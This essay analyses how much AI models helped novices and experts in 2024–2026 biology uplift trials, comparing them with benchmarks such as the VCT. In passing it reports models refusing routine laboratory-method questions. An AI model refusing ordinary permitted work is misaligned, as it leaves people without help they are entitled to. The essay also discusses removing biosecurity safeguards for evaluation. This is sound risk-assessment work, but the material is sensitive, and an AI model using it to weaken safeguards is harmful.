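It is less clear whether the models still had their trained refusals. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Active Site say whether they did or give a refusal rate. Parry and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. "Some" may mean that the other models had no classifiers to remove. Two weeks after the trial ended, Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it had so far applied its real-time classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family.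 The phrase could also mean that a few of the models were helpful-only versions.

Any remaining refusals would have made the models look less useful. The effect was probably small, because the tasks used standard methods and harmless materials, and participants could ask another company's model if one refused. Participants also got step-by-step instructions for cell culture in the chat logs. When Hong and colleagues discuss what went wrong with cloning, they describe incorrect answers and don't mention refusals.

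Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, refused more than half of a set of questions about basic laboratory methods in SecureBio's tests, so a harmless topic doesn't guarantee an answer. But Claude models produced about 26% of the text that participants generated with models, so even a high refusal rate for Claude would have left most of the group's use unaffected. This evidence is indirect, and counting the refusals in the chat logs would be much better.

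### The choice of models and the late arrivals

Hong and colleagues chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they led on the VCT, on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and on a set of cloning problems. At the start of the trial, participants could use o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, among others. If benchmark scores predict usefulness at all, this choice should have increased the measured benefit. It also rules out weak models, by the standards of the time, as an explanation for the trial's results.

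GPT-5 became available at session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35, so participants had GPT-5 for 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for 5. A trial with GPT-5 from the first day might have found a larger benefit, but there is little direct evidence for this. The newer models can't have caused most of the apparent benefit in cell culture, because half of the model group had finished that task after about 31 days, at least a week before GPT-5 became available.

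GPT-5's effect is slightly easier to see on the RNA task, which opened only at session 23, so participants had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could work on it. The model group's advantage, measured as a ratio, was larger on this task than on any other. This would be expected if GPT-5 helped more than the older models, but it is very weak evidence because the ratio is based on only eight successes in one group and five in the other.

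The improvement in models since the trial probably matters more than these late arrivals, but it doesn't explain why 2025 models did well on benchmarks yet helped novices so little that same year.

### Devices, photographs and practice

Participants used the study's laptops and smartphones only during their sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A novice working alone could spend every evening asking a model about the day's failures, which might help more than searching the web. The ban on home study may therefore have reduced the measured benefit of the model, but it also limited the internet group, and the trial did not test its effect.

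Everyone had access to a smartphone, so lack of a camera is unlikely to explain why 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The 40% figure is also probably too high. Claude's chat records did not include uploaded files, so Hong and colleagues could count only the images uploaded to OpenAI's and Google's models. Participants who uploaded images only to Claude were therefore counted as never uploading one.

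Participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), which gives little support to the idea that the missing photographs reduced the benefit. The idea still seems plausible, because a model gets no visual evidence of dying cells unless someone uploads a photograph. Participants also decided when to upload, and those whose cells kept dying had the most reason to do so, so the comparison could hide a real benefit from images.

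The same problem affects the finding that heavier users did no better. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Frustration and effort were similar in the two groups, so Hong and colleagues think the first group was reacting to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work. This suggests that participants with models did not find a much better way of using them as they gained experience, at least not one they noticed.

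Four participants in the internet group broke the rules by using an AI tool. In the exit survey, two said they had done so once and two said occasionally. This would make the groups look more alike, but the effect must be small, since excluding these four people didn't change any of the conclusions.

### Wrong answers in the cloning task

The models' errors in cloning are the best-supported fact about the set-up. For this task, participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA, and which other materials, they needed to build two plasmids. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

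This is surprising because Hong and colleagues had used cloning problems, among other benchmarks, to choose the models. The benchmark's multiple-choice format may partly explain it, since picking the right plan from a list is easier than producing one from an inventory. A novice also may not notice a wrong sequence in a confidently written plan.

The researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task separately, so people could produce the virus without succeeding at cloning. Fourteen of the 77 people in the model group produced it, and they had to succeed at cell culture first. If all 14 had also succeeded at cloning, 18.2% of the group would have completed the core tasks instead of 5.2%. With the internet group unchanged at 6.6%, the difference would have been statistically significant (P of about 0.03).

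So better cloning advice could in principle have made the trial's main result positive, but it is unlikely to have helped that much, because cloning also involves several days of bench work that can fail for other reasons. Four of the 14 had already succeeded at cloning. If better advice had helped half of the other ten succeed, the completion rate would have been 11.7% and the P value about 0.2, still a null result. This calculation leaves out any time that better advice would have saved for other tasks.

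Some of these errors may have come from a lack of tools rather than a lack of biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni as a later system that makes fewer errors of this kind. They list the model families that participants could use but not the reasoning settings or the tools switched on in each chat, so it is hard to judge how many of the errors a better set-up would have prevented.

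### How far the result extends

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough. The organiser who wrote for METR adds that outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model, so a trial that starts soon after a release will miss them.

Other parts of the design made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. It also simplified some tasks, especially cloning, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. The completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore probably higher than novices would achieve without this support. The effect on the ratio between the two groups is less clear. A model might help greatly with ordering supplies and setting up a laboratory,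 or it might make as many mistakes there as it did in cloning.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use only the internet, while the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, with "deep research", a mode for longer investigations.

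On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had finished. The count for the internet group is uncertain, because Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person succeeded, which would make two, but give the total as three. Three is probably right, because a figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, puts the o1 group ahead by one person.

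The pilot's set-up also changed during development. At first, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video, sound and text. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to o1 with typed questions, which seemed to solve the problem. Participants then complained that o1's answers were too long and slowed them down. A benchmark would not usually detect this, because a correct answer gets the same mark however long it takes to read.

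Romero-Severson and colleagues don't mention safeguards in their description of the set-up, so participants may have used the ordinary product. The task was routine, so refusals were probably rare. The help from staff matters more, because an expert stepped in whenever someone in either group got stuck, which would tend to narrow the difference between the groups' results.

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Some had "a version of Claude" and the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve on the internet-only results. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model it used or whether the model had safeguards, though it says in the same article that it removed safeguards for its trials of written plans.

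The tasks in these two pilots were so easy that many people succeeded without a model, while the core tasks in the larger Active Site trial were so hard that almost everyone failed with or without one. Either way, a real benefit is difficult to see. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy task harder by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples. That could produce a more useful success rate, but it would also favour whichever group had better help with diagnosing faults, so the size of the uplift would depend partly on the obstacles the organisers chose.

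They also argue that researchers should stop seeking statistical significance in such studies and should record in detail where people get stuck. The larger trial partly supports this view. The most informative finding about its configuration, the errors in cloning, came from chat logs and requests for materials rather than from the main outcome. But observing ten people in detail could not have ruled out a very large effect, and the larger trial gives some evidence against one.

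### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported the most positive results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

An odds ratio of 4.7 means that people with models had 4.7 times the odds of success, but their probability of success was higher by a smaller factor. Suppose that 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.25, and multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. In this hypothetical case, people with models would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the result as making success "almost five times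 more likely", which would be accurate only if success was rare in both groups.

The participants produced a written protocol, so this result measures planning rather than laboratory skill. AISI grades protocols on a ten-point scale and has tested a selection of them in a laboratory to check the grades. Those tests are good evidence that a high-scoring protocol can work, but they do not show that the novice who wrote it could carry it out.

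UK AISI has also studied people doing laboratory work. Transformer quotes its finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This claim is about what is possible and doesn't compare these novices with people who had only the internet. In Active Site's trial, four people in the model group succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but so did five people without models. UK AISI says it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results.

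AISI attributes its protocol-writing result to "frontier models" without naming them, perhaps because it did not intend its report to compare particular models or companies. Without the model names and safeguard settings, nobody outside AISI can tell how much of the difference from the Active Site result comes from the configuration and how much from the task.

| Study | Participants | Model and tools | Safeguards | Result |
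|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models from three companies, plus the internet | Classifiers off; trained refusals not stated | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 with deep research, by text, plus the internet | Not stated in the methods | First attempt: 3 of 5 with o1, 1 of 5 without |
| Anthropic | 8 | "A version of Claude" | Not stated | No uplift seen; both groups did well |
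| UK AISI, protocol writing | Not given with the result | "Frontier models" | Not given with the result | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high |

The table can't show the effect of any one setting because the models, the users' experience, the amount of human help and the difficulty of the tasks all change from row to row. Hong and colleagues and AISI, whose results look most different, also measured different things. Their results may not conflict, since a model could be much better at helping people write a plan than at helping them carry it out.

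As of autumn 2026, no one appears to have published a wet-lab uplift trial using models released that year. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. After their forecasters had seen the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat with newer models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% would be about five people, one more than completed them in 2025.

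## A trial that put people and models on the same questions

Wet-lab trials and benchmarks involve different tasks, so their results could differ even if every model setting matched. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio avoided this problem by giving people and models questions from the same benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who used models, novices who had only the internet, experts, and models working alone.

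### Participants and main result

Fifty-seven people took part, all with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English literature, psychology and film, worked through six question sets over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet, so each person contributed to both groups. The other 47 had studied science or technical subjects and could program in Python. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one group, usually for a single long computer task.

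The time limits were generous, at 90 minutes for a question from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), five hours for a task from ABC-Bench and 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, a six-part design exercise. Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and said how confident they were in it.

Novices with models scored higher than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies here because accuracy was low in both groups. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by an author at the University of Virginia, repeats the figure as "roughly 4x more accurate".

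The table gives the scores for five of the question sets, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). A blank cell means Zhang and colleagues don't state the score in their text.

| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
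| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (apparently the best model) |
| LAB-Bench | | 42.2% | | 60.5% (apparently the best model) |
| HLE | | 27.8% | | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best model) |

Novices with only the internet were bound to do badly on the VCT, because SecureBio had left out questions that people could answer with a web search. They scored 5.1%, about what guessing would achieve on the shortest questions. The models did help people answer questions that they couldn't answer by searching, but the benefit would probably have been smaller on ordinary biology questions.

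Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, but the experts had no models and much less time. On the VCT, the novices' time limit was three to six times as long as the experts'. The expert VCT score of 22.2% is almost identical to the 22.1% from the original VCT, so it probably comes from that earlier test and covers a different selection of questions.

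Each percentage is based on few answers. The ten participants worked on 60 VCT questions, 40 each from the HPCT and MBCT, 28 from LAB-Bench and 18 from HLE, with only one or two people per question. The novices' 27.8% on HLE matches five right answers out of 18. With four, they would have scored 22%, about the same as the best model.

A few participants also found HLE questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early. Participants found so few LAB-Bench questions online that the organisers only asked them not to look at the answers. This was less of a risk for the HPCT and MBCT, which SecureBio has kept private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*).

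### What the shared questions rule out

Nobody in this trial did laboratory work, so poor bench technique can't explain any case where novices with models scored lower than models alone. The remaining explanations are how people used the models, differences in configuration, and chance.

The novices scored 24 points below the models alone on the MBCT and 18 points below on LAB-Bench. This is surprising because a novice could have copied each question into a model and submitted its answer. About 80% of participants with models did ask for a direct answer at least once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people often trusted the models too little, since participants who deferred to them more tended to score higher. But participants chose how much to defer, so those who deferred more may have differed in other ways, such as choosing better models.

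Participants had difficulty telling good answers from bad ones. About half expressed doubt about which of several models to believe, and 83% said they had checked a model's answer at least once. Even when participants said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was only about 45% with models and 35% without.

The comparison with the best model is also slightly unfair to the novices, who had to choose a model without knowing the answers, and whose options included smaller and older models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who picked at random would expect to get the models' average score, and the novices matched that average on the HPCT. The text gives no average for the MBCT or LAB-Bench, so some of the gap on those tests may come from the choice of model.

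The novices and the models may not have answered exactly the same questions. The novices saw 60 of the VCT's 322 questions, and it isn't clear whether the models working alone answered those 60 or the full set. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had scored 43.8% on the full VCT at its launch. That is 16 points above the novices with models, but a difference in difficulty between the 60 questions and the full set could account for a few of those points.

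The trial helps explain the wet-lab results. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about halfway through data collection, so the trial's participants used much the same generation of models as participants in the laboratory study that summer. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the laboratory, but novices could evidently get useful biological knowledge from these models when the task was to answer a question.

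### Differences in configuration that remained

The models working alone had a simpler set-up than the people did.

| | Models alone, question sets | Models alone, Long-Form Virology | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Not listed | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others; Opus 4 from its release |
| Prompting | One plain prompt, without worked examples | A description of each part, run ten times | Participants' own questions, with follow-ups |
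| Tools | None described | Web access and other tools | The web and Gemini Deep Research |
| Refusals | Scoring rule not stated | Scored as zero | No separate rule; participants submitted their own answers |

Cai, who worked on the study, has called the VCT limited because it measures only single-turn conversations. Participants could ask follow-up questions, try another model or look up a claim. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long summary of what it finds. They used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models.

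The people had more tools and more attempts than the models did, so the trial may understate how much performance was lost when people used the models. With web search and several tries at each question, the models working alone might have been even further ahead on LAB-Bench. On HLE, the novices beat the best model, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people add particular value on less structured questions. The novices' advantage may instead have come from web search, which they had and the models apparently didn't.

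All the participants were novices in biology, but some had tested language models or written prompts professionally, so the group probably got more out of the models than typical beginners would. Most of those who answered the question sets were staff whom the organisers paid by the hour. They had no bonus for correct answers and could stop when they were making no progress. This may have led some people without models to give up early, which would make the models look more useful.

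SecureBio uses the same configuration for every model on its public dashboard so that scores are comparable. A trial in which people choose their own models can't do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of the messages, more than any other model, while only 11% of participants used Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues found that the arrival of Opus 4 had no significant effect on the results. Because so few participants used it, they were unlikely to detect an effect, but Opus 4 also can't be responsible for much of the overall benefit.

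Long-Form Virology had the most differences. The organisers gave human participants the key research paper, while the models working alone had to find suitable literature, which they consistently did. The organisers also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version. Three of the ten marking criteria in the final stage depended on the missing part, so the organisers marked people on the other seven and models on all ten.

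This was the only benchmark on which the models gave novices no measurable benefit. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because having the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. That is plausible, since finding information is one of the main ways the models could have helped.

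### Refusals in the averages

Zhang and colleagues scored refusals on Long-Form Virology as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. If those two had refused everything, the average for all four could not have been above 50%, even if the other two had answered perfectly. Novices with models scored 53.4%, which is above that limit, so their lead over the average model is not evidence that people improved on what the models could do.

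Refusals may also affect the close match on the HPCT, where novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%. The appendix reports refusals outside Long-Form Virology too, but does not explain how they were counted on the question sets or list the models in the average. Zhang and colleagues marked these sets with standard multiple-choice software, which would normally treat a reply with no selected option as wrong, so refusals probably scored zero here too.

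In SecureBio's own tests, Opus 4 refused over 90% of the HPCT questions. Suppose the average covered the same four models as Long-Form Virology, and Opus 4 refused at least 90% of the questions.

- If refusals counted as wrong, Opus 4 scored at most 10%. To bring the average up to 41.1%, the other three must have averaged at least 51%, about ten points more than the novices.
- If the average left refusals out, Opus 4 probably scored above 65%, as it did in SecureBio's tests. The other three must then have averaged less than 33%, about eight points below the novices.

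So the same published average could mean either that people lost much of what most of the models could answer or that they added to it. The first explanation seems more likely, because it follows from the usual way of marking and fits the results on the MBCT and LAB-Bench. Chance could also produce a tie like this, since with 40 to 80 answers the standard error of the novices' score is five to eight points.

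### The claim that safeguards hardly mattered

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques fail to prevent successful dangerous use in biology and "hardly even mitigate" it.

The percentage comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, at least a paragraph long, about how it had gone. A language model labelled the notes, and one label marked any report of struggling with refusals or safety filters. That label applied to 10.4% of participants with models. The notes of the other 89.6% contained no such report.

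The organisers suggested topics for the notes, including when a participant felt stuck and when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but they did not ask about safeguards. So a participant who met several refusals and didn't think them worth mentioning would count among the 89.6%.

Later descriptions make the finding sound more definite. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that ran the study, describes nearly 90% of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers", and *From Protocol to Pipette* says they reported no difficulty. Both count participants who never mentioned a problem as having said they had none.

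There are signs that the labels were unreliable. A separate label for refusals by a model applied to 24.7% of participants with models and to 22.1% of those without, who had no model that could refuse them. The label must often have marked something other than a refusal, and the published codebook doesn't define it.

The percentages can't be shares of participants either, because they fit whole-number counts out of 77 with models and 68 without, and only 57 people took part. The unit may have been one person's work on one benchmark. In that case, 10.4% would be eight of 77 pieces of work, and several of the eight could have come from the same person.

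A refusal rate would have been better evidence, but the organisers do not publish one. They could probably have counted how often the models refused, because their software logged every query except those to Deep Research.

Even a refusal rate would not be enough to measure how much the safeguards reduced the benefit. That would require a comparison group using models without safeguards, which the trial did not have. With safeguards apparently on, the models raised the novices' VCT score from 5.1% to 27.7%. The safeguards did almost nothing if models without them would have raised the score to 28%, but they prevented more than 40% of the possible gain if it would have reached 45%.

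The trial does support the weaker claim that the models' safeguards did not prevent a large benefit on these questions, since novices gained a lot from models that had them. This conclusion is based on the scores and doesn't depend on the 89.6% figure.

Many of the questions, however, were about routine methods and were unlikely to trigger the safeguards. Among the more sensitive tasks, models provided no benefit on Long-Form Virology, where two of them refused nearly everything when tested alone. Refusals could be part of the reason, as could the research paper that everyone received. On the hazardous design task in ABC-Bench, nobody scored any points with or without models, so the safeguards had no visible effect.

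The routine DNA design task in ABC-Bench, by contrast, showed the largest benefit in the study, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models often refuse it. Participants averaged 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but refusals clearly didn't prevent the models from being useful.

The finding is also specific to certain products from 2025. Few participants tried Opus 4, whose real-time classifiers had blocked most VCT questions in Anthropic's own test, and most used models with other safeguards.

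Safeguards also vary too much between models for one percentage to describe them all. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers both small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and large ones, such as GPT-5.5 Pro. Their refusal rates for dangerous requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A trial with several models at once measures the combined effect of their safeguards, and the strictest safeguards may hardly affect the result if participants mostly use the other models.

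Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, which are easy to recognise. They did not test this, since no group received deliberately misleading answers. Such a safeguard would mislead honest researchers whose questions triggered it by mistake. It would also make benchmarks harder to interpret, because testers can count refusals and correct for them but can't tell a deliberately wrong answer from a real error.

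## Developers' trials on models without safeguards

Zhang and colleagues could not measure how much safeguards had reduced the novices' gains, because no participant used a model without safeguards. Outside researchers rarely get access to such a model, but its developer always has access. Anthropic has given helpful-only models to people in several trials of written work, and it usually publishes automated virology scores for the same model in the same system card.

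If a model without safeguards refuses neither the benchmark questions nor the trial participants' requests, refusals can't explain why it scores well alone but helps people less than expected. Poor bench technique can't explain it either, because participants in these trials only write. The benchmark and the trial also have to use the same snapshot, or equally capable ones, because a disappointing trial result could otherwise come from a weaker model.

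### Two early studies

OpenAI published one of the first such trials in January 2024, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly assigned the members of each cohort to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score for written answers by 0.88 points out of ten among experts and 0.25 points among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

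In OpenAI's trial, experts gained 0.63 points more from GPT-4 than students did. The experts used a research-only version that answered risky biology questions directly, while the students used the public version. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the experts knowing what to ask and how much came from the model variant. With about 25 people in each group, the difference could also be chance. To separate the effects of expertise and model variant, OpenAI would have needed to give some experts the public version or some students the research-only one.

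RAND, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in the same month. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a fictional attack over seven weeks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. RAND did not name its two models, so readers can't compare the result with benchmark scores for the same configuration.

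### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use extended thinking and Claude's research tools through the ordinary chat website. Participants could use any other software, but the organisers gave them no advice about tools. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

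The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic gives the uplift as a ratio to the control group, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

The groups were small, so the results are very uncertain, and Anthropic doesn't say what the ± figures mean. The true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% margins, or from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations between participants, with nine people per group. Opus 4 very probably helped in either case. The evidence for Sonnet 4 is weaker. If the figures are 95% margins, its lead over the control group is 17 points, with a margin of 17 points.

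The uncertainty matters because Anthropic had set thresholds for the ratio. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 or below and significantly higher at 5 or above. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the higher risk, and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. The trial could not have produced a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a group that wrote only perfect plans would have had a ratio of 4.

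The result applies to the model without safeguards. In a separate test of single harmful requests, Anthropic found that the safeguards it added to Opus 4 at release blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts. An ordinary customer would therefore probably have got much less help from the released model.

### Planning results beside benchmark scores

The trial included two new models, and Deloitte regraded an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its updated rubric. This allows a rough comparison with the automated tests in the same card.

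| Model | Uplift in the planning trial | Long virology task | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53× | Lowest of the three | Second |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70× | 0.55 | Third |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | 0.83 | First |

The models rank in the same order on the long virology task, which they work through with tools, as they do in the trial. The order differs on the VCT, where Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 even though it gave people slightly more help in the trial. On a third test, 33 questions about biological weapons, the three models scored almost the same. Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 18 questions, and the two newer models each did so on 17. Those scores don't reflect the increase in uplift from 1.53 to 2.53.

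Three models are too few to establish that a long task predicts a planning trial better than separate questions do, and the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the trial is far smaller than the margin of error. The idea is plausible, though, because long tasks and planning trials both require many connected decisions.

Anthropic tested the Sonnet 4 group with an earlier snapshot that it thought was probably less capable than the finished model. With the finished Sonnet 4, the group's result might have been higher and the 21-point gap to the Opus 4 group smaller.

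On the long virology task, the final safety-trained versions scored higher than the helpful-only ones. A trial with a helpful-only model can therefore underestimate the product's knowledge, even though using that model removes the refusals. On a second long task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 for the part the main model refused, so that score combines results from two variants.

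### Protocol trials with experts

Anthropic later set a more specialised task for better-qualified people, asking PhD-level scientists to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a difficult problem in virology. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, under which a protocol could have up to 18 critical failures. According to Anthropic, even one would probably make a protocol unworkable.

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, participants using the model scored an average of 0.668 out of 1 and made an average of 5.8 critical failures. The average score was 0.498 with Opus 4 and 0.403 with Sonnet 3.7, with 8.36 and 9.57 critical failures respectively. Results improved with each newer model, but participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and only two in the Opus 4 trial, so the extra time may explain part of the difference between those two.

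To allow for differences in trial length, Anthropic compares each group that used a model with an internet-only control group from the same trial. The ratio of the model group's score to the control group's was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Dividing the model groups' scores by these ratios gives control scores of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the longer Opus 4.5 trial, a rise of about 24%. Scores with the model rose by 34% between the two trials, but the ratio rose by only 8%. If extra time helps both groups by the same proportion, most of the apparent progress from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 came from the longer deadline.

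The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a third time limit, three days. The table gives that card's protocol results for the three Opus models. The VCT figure for Opus 4 is an inference from the Opus 4.5 card, where Anthropic lists Opus 4.1's 42.9% as the previous high score.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) | VCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 | At most 42.9% |
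| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 | 47.7% |

People with more days scored higher and made fewer critical failures, whichever model they had. Users of Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was newer and level with Opus 4.5 on the VCT. They had one day less, which is a simpler explanation than Opus 4.6 being less useful or the VCT failing to detect a decline. This can't be confirmed without the ratio to the control group, which Anthropic doesn't state in its written results for Opus 4.6.

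Opus 4.5's score also changed between the two cards, from 0.668 to 0.61, and its number of failures changed from 5.8 to 5.6. Anthropic does not explain these changes in its account of the trial. The score changed by almost two-thirds of the 0.09 difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so small differences between models in these trials deserve little weight.

Participants in both trials used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, while the VCT scores are the highest from any snapshot. Anthropic considered the earlier snapshots comparable to the released models, so the difference in snapshots probably accounts for no more than a point or two on the VCT. The tools are harder to compare because Anthropic lists search and research tools for its automated knowledge tests, but doesn't list the tools participants had in the protocol trials.

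### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, had the best result so far. *Section 2*, an online summary of the biology and autonomy tests in its system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using the model. A wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, puts the internet-only group at 11.6. The model's VCT score was 57.4%, nine points above Opus 4.6, so the trial and the benchmark moved in the same direction.

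It is less clear how much the average protocol score improved. *Section 2* gives a range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". That label could mean that people used the model with extra software, or that the model wrote the protocol by itself. The ratio of 2.5 therefore isn't comparable with the 1.97 for Opus 4.5. *Section 2* also doesn't state the time limit or whether the model was helpful-only.

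The same card includes a second human trial, about a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, the judges found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the company's overall judgement about risk, so it can't be compared numerically with a ratio measured in a trial.

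Anthropic ran no human trial for Claude Opus 5, even though the model scored higher than Mythos 5 on the VCT. Anthropic explained that its automated tests are designed to draw out as much of a model's ability as possible, and that getting the most scientific help from a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for researchers with substantial experience using one. If that is right, a gap between benchmarks and human trials should remain even when the participants are experts and the model never refuses.

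### Whether trials and benchmarks moved together

Across the protocol trials, models with higher VCT scores mostly had better results. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4 on both measures, and Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 on both. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the VCT score barely changed and the protocols got worse. The deadline also changed between these two models, so this is weak evidence that the two measures disagree.

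The Opus 4.6 system card also describes a separate trial with more even conditions. Twenty scientists with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods, with or without Claude. Those with Claude had web search and extended thinking, and scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic found no significant difference between people who used Opus 4.6 and those who used Opus 4.5.

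Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on SecureBio's automated questions about creative biology, 15% higher than Opus 4.5's 0.524, but the trial result stayed level. With only about ten people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a 15% improvement in the reports. The benchmark and the trial may really disagree, or there may have been a small benefit that the trial couldn't detect.

The level of the scores is more puzzling than their direction. Opus 4.5 scored more than twice the virologists' average on the VCT, yet PhD-level scientists using a version without safeguards still made 5.8 critical failures per protocol. Refusals can explain very little of these failures, and laboratory skill can't explain any of them.

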